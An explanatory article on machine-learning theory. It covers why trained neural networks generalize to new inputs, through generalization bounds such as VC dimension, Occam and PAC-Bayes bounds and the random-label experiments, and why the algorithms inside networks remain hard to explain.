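# Why trained neural networks succeed on new inputs, and why the algorithms inside them remain unexplained

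## Learning from examples and the two questions it raises

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and passes it through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total. One common rule turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The last layer produces an answer, such as "cat", a diagnosis or the next word of a sentence. A small network for classifying pictures has around a hundred thousand weights, and the networks behind chatbots have billions. A computer program sets these weights, rather than a person choosing each one. During training, the program adjusts them repeatedly until the network gives mostly right answers on a set of examples.

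A network trained on a set of examples usually also does well on inputs outside that set, but it is not obvious why. For nearly every trained network, nobody can state the procedure it uses to reach its answers.

### How training works

Barak's *Puzzles of modern machine learning* (2019) uses the task of telling dogs from cats as its running example. Each training example is a pair $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is the list of pixel values in one picture and $y_i$ is its label, $+1$ for a dog and $-1$ for a cat. Before training, engineers fix the network's architecture, which specifies the number of units, how they connect and what rule each one applies. The weights are set during training. An architecture therefore defines a family of functions, one for each possible setting of the weights. This family is called the hypothesis class, and training picks one function from it.

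Training picks the network's weights using a loss function, which takes the network's answer and the correct label and returns a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Training uses a smooth measure, such as the square of the difference between the network's output and the label, rather than a count of mistakes. A tiny adjustment to a weight nearly always leaves the count unchanged, so the count is little help in deciding which way to adjust the weight.

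For a smooth loss, calculus gives a slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, and gradient descent moves every weight a short way against its own slope. One step for a single weight $w_i$, in a simplified version of the formula that Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give, looks like this:

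$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i^{\text{old}} - \epsilon \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ is the learning rate, a small number that the engineer sets.

A toy network with one weight illustrates the formula. It computes $w \cdot x$, and its only training example has input 2 and correct answer 6. If $w$ starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared loss is $(6-2)^2 = 16$. The slope of the loss is $-16$, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight to 2.6, and the loss drops to 0.64. Another step brings the weight to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.03. The weight is approaching 3, although nobody programmed the rule "multiply by three".

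Real training does the same with millions of weights, usually on a small random batch of examples at each step (hence "stochastic" gradient descent). Unlike in the toy example, the slope for one weight depends on the current values of all the others, so each adjustment changes the slopes used for the next one. Stein and Raidl call this a feedback loop and suggest it is one reason the course of training is so hard to work out on paper.

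### Errors on old and new examples

People train networks to use them on new inputs, so low loss on the training examples is not enough. A program could store every training picture with its label and answer "dog" for any picture that has no exact match. Its training error, the share of mistakes on the examples used for training, would be zero. On new pictures, half of cats and half of dogs, it would be wrong half the time. This program overfits, meaning that it fits its training examples far better than other examples from the same source. Its generalization gap, the difference between its training error and its expected error on new examples, is 50 percentage points.

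Nobody can observe the expected error directly, so researchers estimate it. They hold some labelled examples back from training and measure how often the network gets them wrong, which gives the test error. This estimate assumes that all the training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution. A distribution here assigns every possible labelled picture some probability of turning up, and "independent" means that one draw has no influence on the next. The test then works like an opinion poll. Because the network is already fixed before it is tested, its error rate on the held-back pictures differs from its true rate only by chance, and chance matters less as the sample grows. For a collection of fast-food photographs with only 300 test images, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the margin at about 5.6 percentage points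 either way; with 10,000 images it would be about one point. The training examples cannot be used for this estimate, because training selected the function to suit them.

The assumption that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples is a strong one. The pictures from a self-driving car's camera, for example, do not come from the collection engineers used to train its network. Barak describes a study in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues put together a new set of images very similar to the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Networks trained on the original collection did significantly worse on the new images, although those that scored better on the old test set also tended to score better on the new one. Most of the theory concerns generalization in the strict sense, which means success on new inputs from the same source and does not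 guarantee success on inputs from other sources.

Success on new inputs needs explaining even in the strict sense. The memorising program is an extreme case, but large networks can behave in much the same way. Barak explains how to find weights with which a network labels every training picture correctly but does worse than a coin toss on new ones. Ordinary training could in principle end at such weights, but it usually doesn't. So the first question is why the function that training finds works on new inputs.

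### The same answers by different steps

A theorem that a certain network will mislabel at most 2% of new pictures would answer that question completely, but it would not explain how the network tells a dog from a cat.

A mathematical function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, while an algorithm is a series of steps for getting from one to the other. The neuroscientist David Marr illustrated the difference in 1982 with a cash register, an example that the course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarize. The register's function is addition. Its algorithm adds the lowest digits first and carries when their sum exceeds 9, and its wires and transistors perform these steps.

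For 47 + 38, that register adds 7 and 8 to get 15, puts down 5, carries 1, and adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, so the answer is 85. A different register might look up the answer at row 47, column 38 of a table with a hundred rows and a hundred columns. Both give the same answers for all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, so receipts for those sums wouldn't show which method a register uses. But carrying also works for 147 + 38, and the table has no row 147. A fault in the carrying would also affect every sum that needs a carry, whereas a misprint in the table would affect only one.

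Networks can differ in the same way. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute their answers in radically different ways, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. A network may also use a method that nobody teaches in school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three mid-sized language models add by manipulating numbers laid out along a helix. The second question is therefore what steps a given trained network follows to compute its answers.

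A trained network multiplies, adds, applies its fixed rule and repeats. Anyone who has the weights could in principle follow these steps by hand, though it would take centuries. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, grant that the network is transparent in this "numerically trivial" sense. But they find no intelligible account of the rules that turn inputs into outputs, something on the level of "add the lowest digits and carry".

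Duede and Davey take their own example from mathematics. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The program had to check 1,834 graphs, diagrams of points and connecting lines. No human could read through the whole run, but Appel and Haken knew what the program was doing at every stage, because it followed the steps they would have taken. Duede and Davey then imagine a mathematician who trains a network to recognise four-colourable graphs. The network has never made a mistake on graphs held back from training, and it classifies all 1,834 as four-colourable. The test record gives the mathematician good reason to expect this result to be right, but it doesn't show how the network judged any of the graphs.

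### Learning opacity and prediction opacity

Philosophers have two terms that roughly match these questions. Stein and Raidl use "learning opacity" for not understanding how a network learned, that is, how its weights changed during training and what phenomena appeared along the way. "Prediction opacity" means not knowing which real-world patterns the finished function encodes.

The match is only approximate. Success on new inputs is just one thing a theory of learning would have to explain, and a theorem about all the functions in a hypothesis class might explain it without tracking the weights at all. Similarly, someone might discover that a network relies on the shape of the ears and still not know the steps by which it detects an ear.

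Learning opacity is odd because researchers have the code, the data and the starting weights, and can rerun training and record every step. Stein and Raidl argue that researchers still often cannot foresee what will happen. They cite Kaiming He and colleagues, who found that the same network learned or failed to learn depending on a single parameter of the random distribution that supplied its starting weights. They also cite Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, who found that a change to one training picture, too slight for the eye to notice, flipped the trained network's answers on 16 of 30 test pictures.

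Stein and Raidl conclude from this sensitivity that some of the opacity may be irreducible. That may be true of individual answers, but it is less convincing for error rates, which the first question is about. Error rates can be steady even when individual answers are erratic. Ahmed trained three networks with different layer sizes on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and their test accuracies all fell between 82% and 84%.

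### Why reading the weights is not enough

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines in a course. After training, researchers have every weight and can compute any value inside the network. Yet Lillicrap and Kording write that neither they nor anyone they know can say how it decides between a cat and a dog, except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

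The algorithms inside trained networks are hard to explain partly because nobody designed them. An ordinary program follows its author's plan, which a reader can often reconstruct from the code. Barez and colleagues write that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Anthropic (2025) acknowledges in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that the strategies its Claude models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

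A recent experiment gives some idea of how much a design helps. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, wrote out the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout, with no training. Astra worked out a strategy and translated it into weights, leaving about 96% of them at zero. Two language models, working separately, then translated the weights back into Python code. They could analyse the weights but not run the network, and both of their programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The strategy was simple. Two units register the ball's direction, four more calculate where it will come down after bouncing off the walls, and the next layer sends the paddle to that spot.

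Models had less success decoding networks that had learned by training. The team trained some on games that included Whac-A-Mole, and gave Astra the roughly 17,000 weights of each. Astra recovered the layout of the board, including its nine holes, but mostly missed how the games worked. It said the player collects a mole by stepping on it, but the player has to stop and strike. The comparison is not quite fair, because the models that decoded the Breakout network could use Python, while Astra had no tools for the trained ones. Still, the weights look very different. A trained Breakout network uses nearly all of its weights, with a typical size of 0.08, while Astra's hand-built one has a few large weights that work as on/off switches.

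Another difficulty is that weights carry no labels. A line in a program might compare a variable named "ear_length" to a threshold, but a weight is just a number on a connection between two units. Even the outputs have no names. Output 2 of a network means "bird" only because the people who prepared the data gave birds that number. Ahmed tested the effect of this by giving Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, every weight of a CIFAR-10 network as plain text. The model correctly found that the outputs fall into two groups, vehicles and animals. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that output 2, for example, stood for airplanes. The network was as accurate as before, and Claude found the two groups at their new positions, but it misidentified every pair of classes it went on to interpret, apparently because it relied on CIFAR-10's usual order. It could recover the groups from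 the weights, but the weights didn't contain the class names. This was a single run with a single model, and a reader who could also feed pictures through the network would soon see which output responds to airplanes. Identifying what units inside the network stand for is much harder, because there is no list of the possibilities.

Some theorists hold that general theory already explains why trained networks succeed on new inputs, through generalization bounds (theorems that cap the error on new inputs) that take account of how simple the learned function is. Others reply that no such theorem yet explains the success of the deep networks people actually use. Still others look to the training process, and argue that gradient descent favours functions that generalize, even though many others fit the examples equally well. Researchers also disagree about whether the steps inside a network can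 be explained. Those in mechanistic interpretability maintain that they can recover a learned algorithm from a network's weights and internal activity, by finding features that represent properties of the input and the circuits that connect them. Sceptics answer that a complete account of a large network is out of reach, perhaps because the world it learned from has too much detail for any description a person could take in.

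## The view that general theory already explains success on new inputs

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Theorists who hold this view rely on theorems from the 1970s to the 1990s. These theorems grow out of the idea that if a function fits many examples and came from a small set of candidates, luck is an unlikely explanation of the fit. It is hard to say what counts as a small set when the candidates are networks with millions of weights.

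### From one function to a whole class

Any single function that mislabels 10% of all cat and dog pictures labels a random picture correctly with probability 0.9. Because the training pictures are drawn independently, the probability that it labels 100 of them all correctly is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000.

Training, though, searches many functions and keeps one that fits. If the hypothesis class contains a million functions this bad, about 27 of them will on average look perfect on 100 pictures, and training may well return one of those. More pictures solve the problem. On 200 pictures, the probability that a given bad function looks perfect drops to about 7 in 10 billion. The probability that at least one of the million does is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, about 1 in 1,400. Mathematicians call this the union bound, and it holds even if the functions tend to make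 the same mistakes.

Most learned functions get some training examples wrong, so the general version has to allow for that. Write $\hat{R}(h)$ for the training error of a function $h$, and $R(h)$ for its true error, meaning its expected error on new examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, covers a single function chosen in advance. On $n$ examples, the probability that $R(h)$ exceeds $\hat{R}(h)$ by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. For a class of $N$ functions, the union bound raises this to $N e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting that total equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives a generalization bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class satisfies

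$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 50,000 examples, a million functions and $\delta = 0.01$, the true error is at most 1.4 percentage points above the training error. A trillion functions would raise this limit to only 1.8 points, because it depends on the logarithm of $N$.

Because this bound holds for all the functions at once, it also holds for whichever one training returns. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, calls this a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantee. He cautions that the 99% describes the whole procedure of drawing a sample and picking a function. Concluding that a particular function, picked from a sample already in hand, has a 99% chance of meeting the bound requires a separate argument.

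### Infinite classes and VC dimension

The formula gives no useful bound for an infinite class. Infinitely many straight lines could divide a plane into a "cat" side and a "dog" side, so $\ln N$ is infinite, even though lines are among the simplest classifiers. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis dealt with this in 1971 by counting the different ways a class can label a given set of points, so that two lines count as one if they agree on the label of every point.

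Their measure, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Lines can label the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot label any set of four points in all sixteen. For example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3. For a class of VC dimension $d$, the generalization gap is at most about a constant times $\sqrt{d \ln n / n}$.

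In 1984 Leslie Valiant turned reasoning of this kind into a definition of learning. A class of functions is learnable in his sense if some algorithm, given a moderate number of examples, will probably return a function that is approximately correct, whatever the distribution. This is usually called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". The online introduction *VC Theory Overview* explains that, leaving aside the amount of computation needed, the learnable classes are exactly those with a finite VC dimension. It gives the class of all yes/no functions of $k$ binary inputs as an example of a hopeless case. This class contains every possible labelling of every possible input, so its VC dimension is $2^k$. With 20 inputs that is more than a million, and knowing the labels of some inputs doesn't help predict the rest.

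Neural networks normally have a finite VC dimension, so the theorems apply to them. But their VC dimension is very large and grows with the number of weights, and the theorems require far more data than networks need in practice. *VC Theory Overview* attributes this gap to the worst case, because the bound must hold for every labelling rule a network can express, including some it could learn only from an enormous number of examples. Wilson agrees that VC dimension does not explain the success of neural networks, but he bases his own argument on a different way of dividing up the probability of failure.

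### A bound based on description length

The union bound above gave every function the same share of the failure probability, $\delta/N$, but the shares can differ. Suppose someone gives each function $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before seeing the training examples, with the weights summing to at most 1, and allows $h$ a failure probability of $P(h)\,\delta$. The total is still at most $\delta$. Setting $e^{-2nt^2}$ equal to $P(h)\,\delta$ gives each function its own gap, which is smaller for functions with larger weights. The class can even be infinite, as long as one can list its members.

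A natural choice is to give more weight to functions with short descriptions. Fix a code in which every function has a description in bits, and in which no complete description is the beginning of another. If $L(h)$ is the number of bits for $h$, the weights $2^{-L(h)}$ never add up to more than 1. With the three codewords 0, 10 and 11, for instance, they are ½, ¼ and ¼. The result is the Occam bound, which takes its name from Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simple explanations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function satisfies

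$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 50,000 training examples and $\delta = 0.01$ again, a function with a description of 1,000 bits has a true error at most about 8 points above its training error. If it makes no training errors, the calculation with $0.9^{100}$ leads to a tighter bound, $(L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))/n$, which is 1.4% here. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each takes 32 million bits to write out in full, and the Occam bound on its error is nearly 1,500%. Above roughly 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, the gap passes 100 points and the bound rules out nothing. For the bound to guarantee that a function beats a coin toss between cats and dogs, the function's description has to fit into about 36,000 bits.

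The bound also gives the right result for memorising. Suppose someone labels the 50,000 pictures by tossing a coin, so that nothing about a picture helps to predict its label. There are far fewer short descriptions than possible lists of labels, so nearly every such list needs a description of about 50,000 bits, one per picture. The bound then allows a gap of about 59 points, so it guarantees nothing better than guessing. A larger sample would not change this, because the description would grow with it.

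The bound holds only if the code is fixed before anyone sees the examples. Otherwise one could train a network, name the result "0" and claim that its description is one bit long. But the code doesn't have to be a good guess about the world. If every function that fits the data has a long description, the bound is loose but still true. Sterkenburg uses similar guarantees, with VC dimension as the measure of simplicity, to justify trading some fit for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. The notebook entry *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) disputes the common idea that bounds based on program length prove Occam's razor.

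### PAC-Bayes and spreads of functions

The Occam bound applies to one function at a time. PAC-Bayes, a method that David McAllester developed in the late 1990s, instead bounds the average true error of functions drawn from a probability distribution $Q$ over the class. Its formula replaces $L(h)\ln 2$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$, which measures how far $Q$ departs from the weights $P$ chosen before training.

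A spread of functions can take fewer bits to specify than a single function. Suppose $P$ treats all $2^{32}$ values of some weight in a network as equally likely, so that naming one of them takes 32 bits. If any of $2^{20}$ neighbouring values would work about equally well, $Q$ can cover all of them evenly, and the divergence for this weight is only 12 bits. A network that tolerates a lot of imprecision in its weights therefore gets a better bound. If $Q$ instead puts all its probability on a single function $h$, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$, and the result is almost the same as the Occam bound. Wilson emphasises this case because many people believe that PAC-Bayes only applies to networks with random weights.

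Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes in 2017 to get non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. As Wilson reports, their bounds for pictures of handwritten digits were non-vacuous with real labels but vacuous with random ones.

### Soft preferences in place of hard limits

Wilson explains why bounds like these suit neural networks by means of a much simpler model, a polynomial curve through a set of points. A polynomial of high order can bend many times, so it can pass through every point and still be badly wrong in between. The traditional remedy is a hard limit, such as allowing nothing above a quadratic. Wilson keeps the high-order polynomial $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x^j$ and gives it a loss with a growing penalty:

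$$\text{loss} = \text{misfit} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

If $\gamma$ is 2, a coefficient of 1 on $x$ adds 2 to the penalty, while a coefficient of 1 on $x^{15}$ adds 32,768. When the points lie on a straight line, countless wiggly curves also pass through them, but the line has by far the smallest penalty. When the points follow a complicated curve, the higher terms reduce the misfit by more than they add to the penalty. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias. The model can still represent every function it could before, but among functions that fit equally well, training favors the one with the smallest penalty.

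Wilson compared a quadratic, an ordinary 15th-order polynomial and a penalised 15th-order polynomial on three problems of different complexity, with training sets of various sizes. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the others in every case. A 150th-order version gave reasonable curves for both simple and complicated structured data, even though it could also fit pure noise exactly, which is the ability that makes VC dimension large. Large networks can likewise fit random labels, which led others to say theory needed rethinking. Wilson replies that by this standard polynomials would need rethinking too.

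The penalty works much like the weights $P(h)$ in the Occam bound, and a hard limit amounts to giving some functions zero weight. VC dimension depends on the whole class of functions, but the Occam bound depends on the function that training returned, so a huge class doesn't weaken the bound if that function is simple.

Wilson wrote the polynomial's preference for simple solutions into its loss, but typical networks are trained without a comparable penalty. He argues that they have such a preference anyway, and that it gets stronger with size. He cites evidence that larger networks, once trained, can be stored in less memory than smaller ones. The reason may be that simple solutions make up a larger share of the weight settings that fit the data as networks grow, but he says why this happens is still an open question.

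The bound doesn't require an answer to that question. Wilson's recipe is to train a network with any method, measure its training error and the size of the stored file, and put both numbers into the formula. With a refined version of this approach, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues showed in 2022 that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with 95% confidence. The guarantee is close to the actual test errors of Ahmed's three small networks, although the best networks do much better. Getting this guarantee also requires severe compression. Under the Occam formula, even a function with no training errors would have to fit into about 4,000 bits to get the 16.6% bound. A tighter formula for functions with no training errors allows about 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes.

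### Bounds for language models

Wilson co-authored three papers that extend these bounds to language models. Each theorem is narrower than the claim that language models generalize.

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Giving them all equal probability results in a loss of 15.62 bits on every token, so any bound above that is vacuous.

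Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first bounds below that line in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They treated whole documents as the independent examples, because tokens in the same document depend on one another. They also mixed a little uniform guessing into every prediction, because the loss has no upper limit if a model can give the right token a probability near zero. Description length was still an obstacle, since even the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights. To shorten the description, the team started from random weights, which a computer can regenerate from a short seed, and trained only a much shorter list of numbers. Fixed random matrices turned this list into changes to the weights. The finished model can therefore be described with little more than the seed and the list.

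The theorem caps this model's average loss on new documents at 12.12 bits per token, and caps how often its top guess is wrong at 96.41%, against 99.99% for random guessing. Both guarantees are weak. The model is also weak, with a loss of 10.53 bits on held-back text, against 4.35 for a GPT-2 trained in the normal way, and it often produced ungrammatical sentences. For the normal model, which people would want to use, the bound was 70.76 bits and therefore vacuous. In favour of Wilson's view, the same method gave slightly better bounds on the loss for larger versions, up to 849 million weights, whereas counting weights would lead one to expect worse bounds.

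A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted individual tokens as data points, using mathematics for sequences in which each step depends on the earlier ones. There are far more tokens than documents, so the descriptions could be much longer. This allowed them to use Meta's finished LLaMA 2 models with each weight rounded to 2 bits. Using 1.2 trillion tokens, they capped the 7-billion-weight model's loss at 4.28 bits per token and the error rate of its top guess at 47.50%. For the 70-billion-weight model, the caps were 6.39 bits and 58.26%.

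The larger model fits the text better, but its description is ten times as long. At 2 bits per weight, the Occam formula adds about 20 points to the larger model's bound on top-guess error and about 6 to the smaller model's. Most of the difference between the two bounds therefore comes from file size rather than from how well the models predict.

These bounds are far tighter and cover models that write good text, but they cap an unusual quantity. If a fresh next token were drawn for every stretch of text that comes before a token in the collection, the theorem would cap the average loss on those fresh tokens. It does not cover stretches of text that were absent from the collection, which is what most users will type. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that many continuations are usually possible, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model could not do well by repeating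 the one it had seen. They also found that an estimate of this average loss closely tracked how well GPT-2 models of different sizes did on other tasks.

They also checked whether the bounds reflected only word frequencies. On a smaller collection, a table of which token tends to follow which had a bound of 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for the smallest GPT-2. Tables that used more of the preceding text did worse because they took so many bits to write down. The network's better bound therefore reflects regularities that reach further back than the previous word.

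Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, study how the gap changes as models grow with about 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing. Because larger models are trained on proportionally more text, the number of description bits per token stays the same. In their worked example, each weight takes 3 bits, or 0.15 bits per training token, and the gap is at most 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This is a substantial guarantee, since the training loss is around 2 nats and bounds become vacuous at about 11. It applies to a rounded and slightly smoothed version of the model, and again only to new tokens that follow familiar text.

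The team then computed bounds for the Pythia models, a family of open language models, at 4 bits per weight. They left out the largest, with 12 billion weights, because it no longer worked after rounding. For the others, the bound improved with size, partly because the loss varied less from token to token and partly because rounding did less damage. They also used the loss curve from training to estimate how much information the models had absorbed, and found that it grew more slowly than model size. But they concede that this argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". A different loss curve would have produced a different estimate.

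The newest extension concerns models that learn by trial and error. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) took Qwen3.5-4B, an existing language model with 4 billion weights, and trained it further on tasks with answers that a program can check. The tasks covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with between 440,000 and 2.5 million in each area. Here the theorem caps the share of new tasks that the model gets wrong, which users care about directly. Since the original model existed beforehand, only the change to its weights counts towards the description length. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the compressed model's score and 9 to 51 points above the original model's.

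The penalty for description length was 7 to 8 points in three of the areas, which corresponds to a change of about a kilobyte. That is very little for such a gain, and the gain depends on what the original model had already learned. The theorem covers only what the extra training added, so it doesn't explain the original model's success. It also requires that the original model be independent of the sampled tasks, which is hard to verify for a model trained on much of the web. Zhu and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the necessary compression is possible for much larger models, and that the guarantee no longer holds when the tasks come from a different source.

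### What the bounds leave out

Apart from the sample size and $\delta$, the Occam bound depends only on how many training examples a function gets wrong and how many bits it takes to describe, not on the steps by which a network computes it. Zhu and colleagues take advantage of this by first training a large set of parameters without regard to description length, then training a tiny set to imitate the result. The bound applies only to the tiny set, and it would apply equally if someone had guessed those parameters.

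Description length is an unreliable clue to the learned algorithm. For numbers up to 99, the carrying register and the table register described earlier compute the same function, so they have the same true error. A program that carries digits is much shorter than a table with 10,000 entries, and whoever computes the bound can use that program to describe either machine. The bound for the table register would then be based on a procedure that the register doesn't use.

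In practice, researchers describe a network by its compressed weights, which are no easier to understand than the originals. The change to Qwen3.5-4B fits into a kilobyte of numbers, which fixed random matrices spread over the network. A person who studied those numbers would learn nothing about how the model now solves equations.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow has described an ideal case in which we could predict without understanding. It depends on the open question of whether P equals NP, which would mean that whenever a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, it can also quickly find one. A computer can quickly check whether a circuit of simple logic gates labels every training example correctly by running it. So if P equals NP, and the method is fast enough to use, a computer could find the smallest circuit that fits the data. Fortnow wrote in 2009 that learning would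 then become easy: "we simply find the smallest program consistent with the data" (copied to an online discussion group by cplxphil, 2009, in *Fortnow's paper regarding the status of the P vs. NP problem*).

The Occam bound shows why such a circuit would predict well. Suppose the inputs are 1,000 bits long and the smallest circuit that fits 50,000 examples has 200 gates. Each gate takes about 26 bits to describe, 4 for its type and 11 for each of its two inputs, so the whole circuit takes 5,200 bits. The circuit makes no training errors, so the tighter cap applies, and its true error is at most 7.2% with 99% confidence. But as Fortnow points out in the blog post *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023), "you would have no clue why that circuit works". Its small size may even make it harder to read. A human designer would probably use extra gates to compute intermediate results that mean something,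 such as "has pointed ears", while a minimal circuit may use the same gate for several unrelated purposes.

Such a learner is probably impossible in general. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) cites a result by Michael Kearns and Valiant that a method for learning circuits in general would break cryptography. It also gives an example of simplicity that no efficient learner could use, the output of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Fortnow proves that any efficiently computable model that fits such strings at least as well as the uniform distribution, which gives every string the same probability, must be almost identical to it. So although each of these strings has a short description, the best such a model can do is treat them as random. The Occam bound guarantees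 that a short function that fits the training data will do well on new inputs, but not that training can find one, even where one exists.

*Complexity and Explainable AI* includes a reply from another complexity theorist, Ryan Williams, who points out that if P equals NP, a computer could find both the smallest circuit and the shortest proof of any provable claim about it. The proof might be too long for a person to follow, but proof-checking software could confirm it. Such a proof could settle, for example, whether changing a single pixel ever changes the circuit's answer from "cat" to "dog". Someone would still have to think of the question, and a long list of proved facts about a circuit may not explain its steps.

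## The view that deep networks still lack such an explanation

Critics accept the theorems behind the Occam bound but deny that any theorem yet explains why the networks people train in practice do well on new inputs. Their evidence comes mostly from experiments in which a proposed measure of simplicity doesn't distinguish networks that do well on new inputs from those that fail, or indicates less simplicity as performance on them improves.

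### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several standard image networks twice on CIFAR-10, first with the correct labels and then with each of the 50,000 training pictures given a label drawn at random from the ten classes. They kept the architecture and training settings the same. One network, a small version of Google's Inception with 1.65 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy both times. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the correct labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, about what guessing would give.

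Training on random labels slowed down but did not stall, even though there was no pattern to find. The blog post *The paper that killed deep learning theory* reports that training took longer by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5. Networks also fitted pictures of pure noise. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels without any adjustment to its settings for the task. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing.

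The usual precautions against overfitting help, but most of the success on real labels doesn't depend on them. Engineers often penalise large weights (weight decay), switch off random units during training (dropout) and train on randomly altered copies of the pictures. The ImageNet network got 77.84% of test pictures right with all three and 59.80% without them. Dropout and weight decay also didn't stop the network from memorising 91% of the random labels.

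### Why bounds on the whole class fail

A bound based on VC dimension depends only on the hypothesis class and the number of examples, and it must hold for every source of data, including one that assigns labels at random. With random labels, the small Inception network has a training error of zero and a true error of 90%, so a valid bound on its generalization gap must be at least 90 percentage points. The bound is the same with the true labels, because the class and the number of examples are the same, but the actual gap is about 14 points. A tighter bound would have to depend on something besides these two inputs.

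Rademacher complexity, a later measure, has the same problem. To compute it, one labels the training inputs by tossing coins, finds the function in the class that agrees best with the tosses, and averages the agreement over many rounds. The result ranges from about 0 for a class that can't match the coin tosses to 1 for a class that always can. Since networks fit random labels, their score is close to 1, which makes the resulting bound vacuous. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar objection to uniform stability, which measures how much a training method's result can change when someone replaces one example. Uniform stability depends only on the method, which was the same in both experiments, so it can't explain why their results differed.

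"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" concluded that nobody had found a precise formal measure by which such large models count as simple. Wilson replies that description length is such a measure, because a network that has memorised random labels has no short description.

Decision trees illustrate the reply. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes/no questions, and the usual algorithm keeps adding questions until all the training examples in each group share a label. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, point out that this algorithm also memorizes random data and generalizes on real data, yet nobody finds that mysterious. On random labels it ends up giving each example its own branch, so the tree is much bigger, and anyone can tell the two cases apart by its size.

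This answers the objection as Zhang and colleagues put it, but a narrower one remains. The two networks have the same number of weights, so someone has to compress them before the difference shows in their size, as it does with trees. Non-vacuous bounds mostly apply to the compressed networks rather than to the originals.

### Bounds that grow with the data

After 2016, many theorists looked for bounds that use measurements of the trained network, such as the size of its weights, how far they had moved from their starting values, and the margin between the correct class's score and the next highest. These measurements can differ between a network that has learned something and one that has memorised its training data.

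Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how these bounds change with the number of training examples, $m$. They trained a five-layer network on the MNIST handwritten digits until it classified 99% of the training examples correctly by a wide margin. The test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, while two leading bounds rose at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the test error therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7, and the bounds grew by a factor of at least 4.8.

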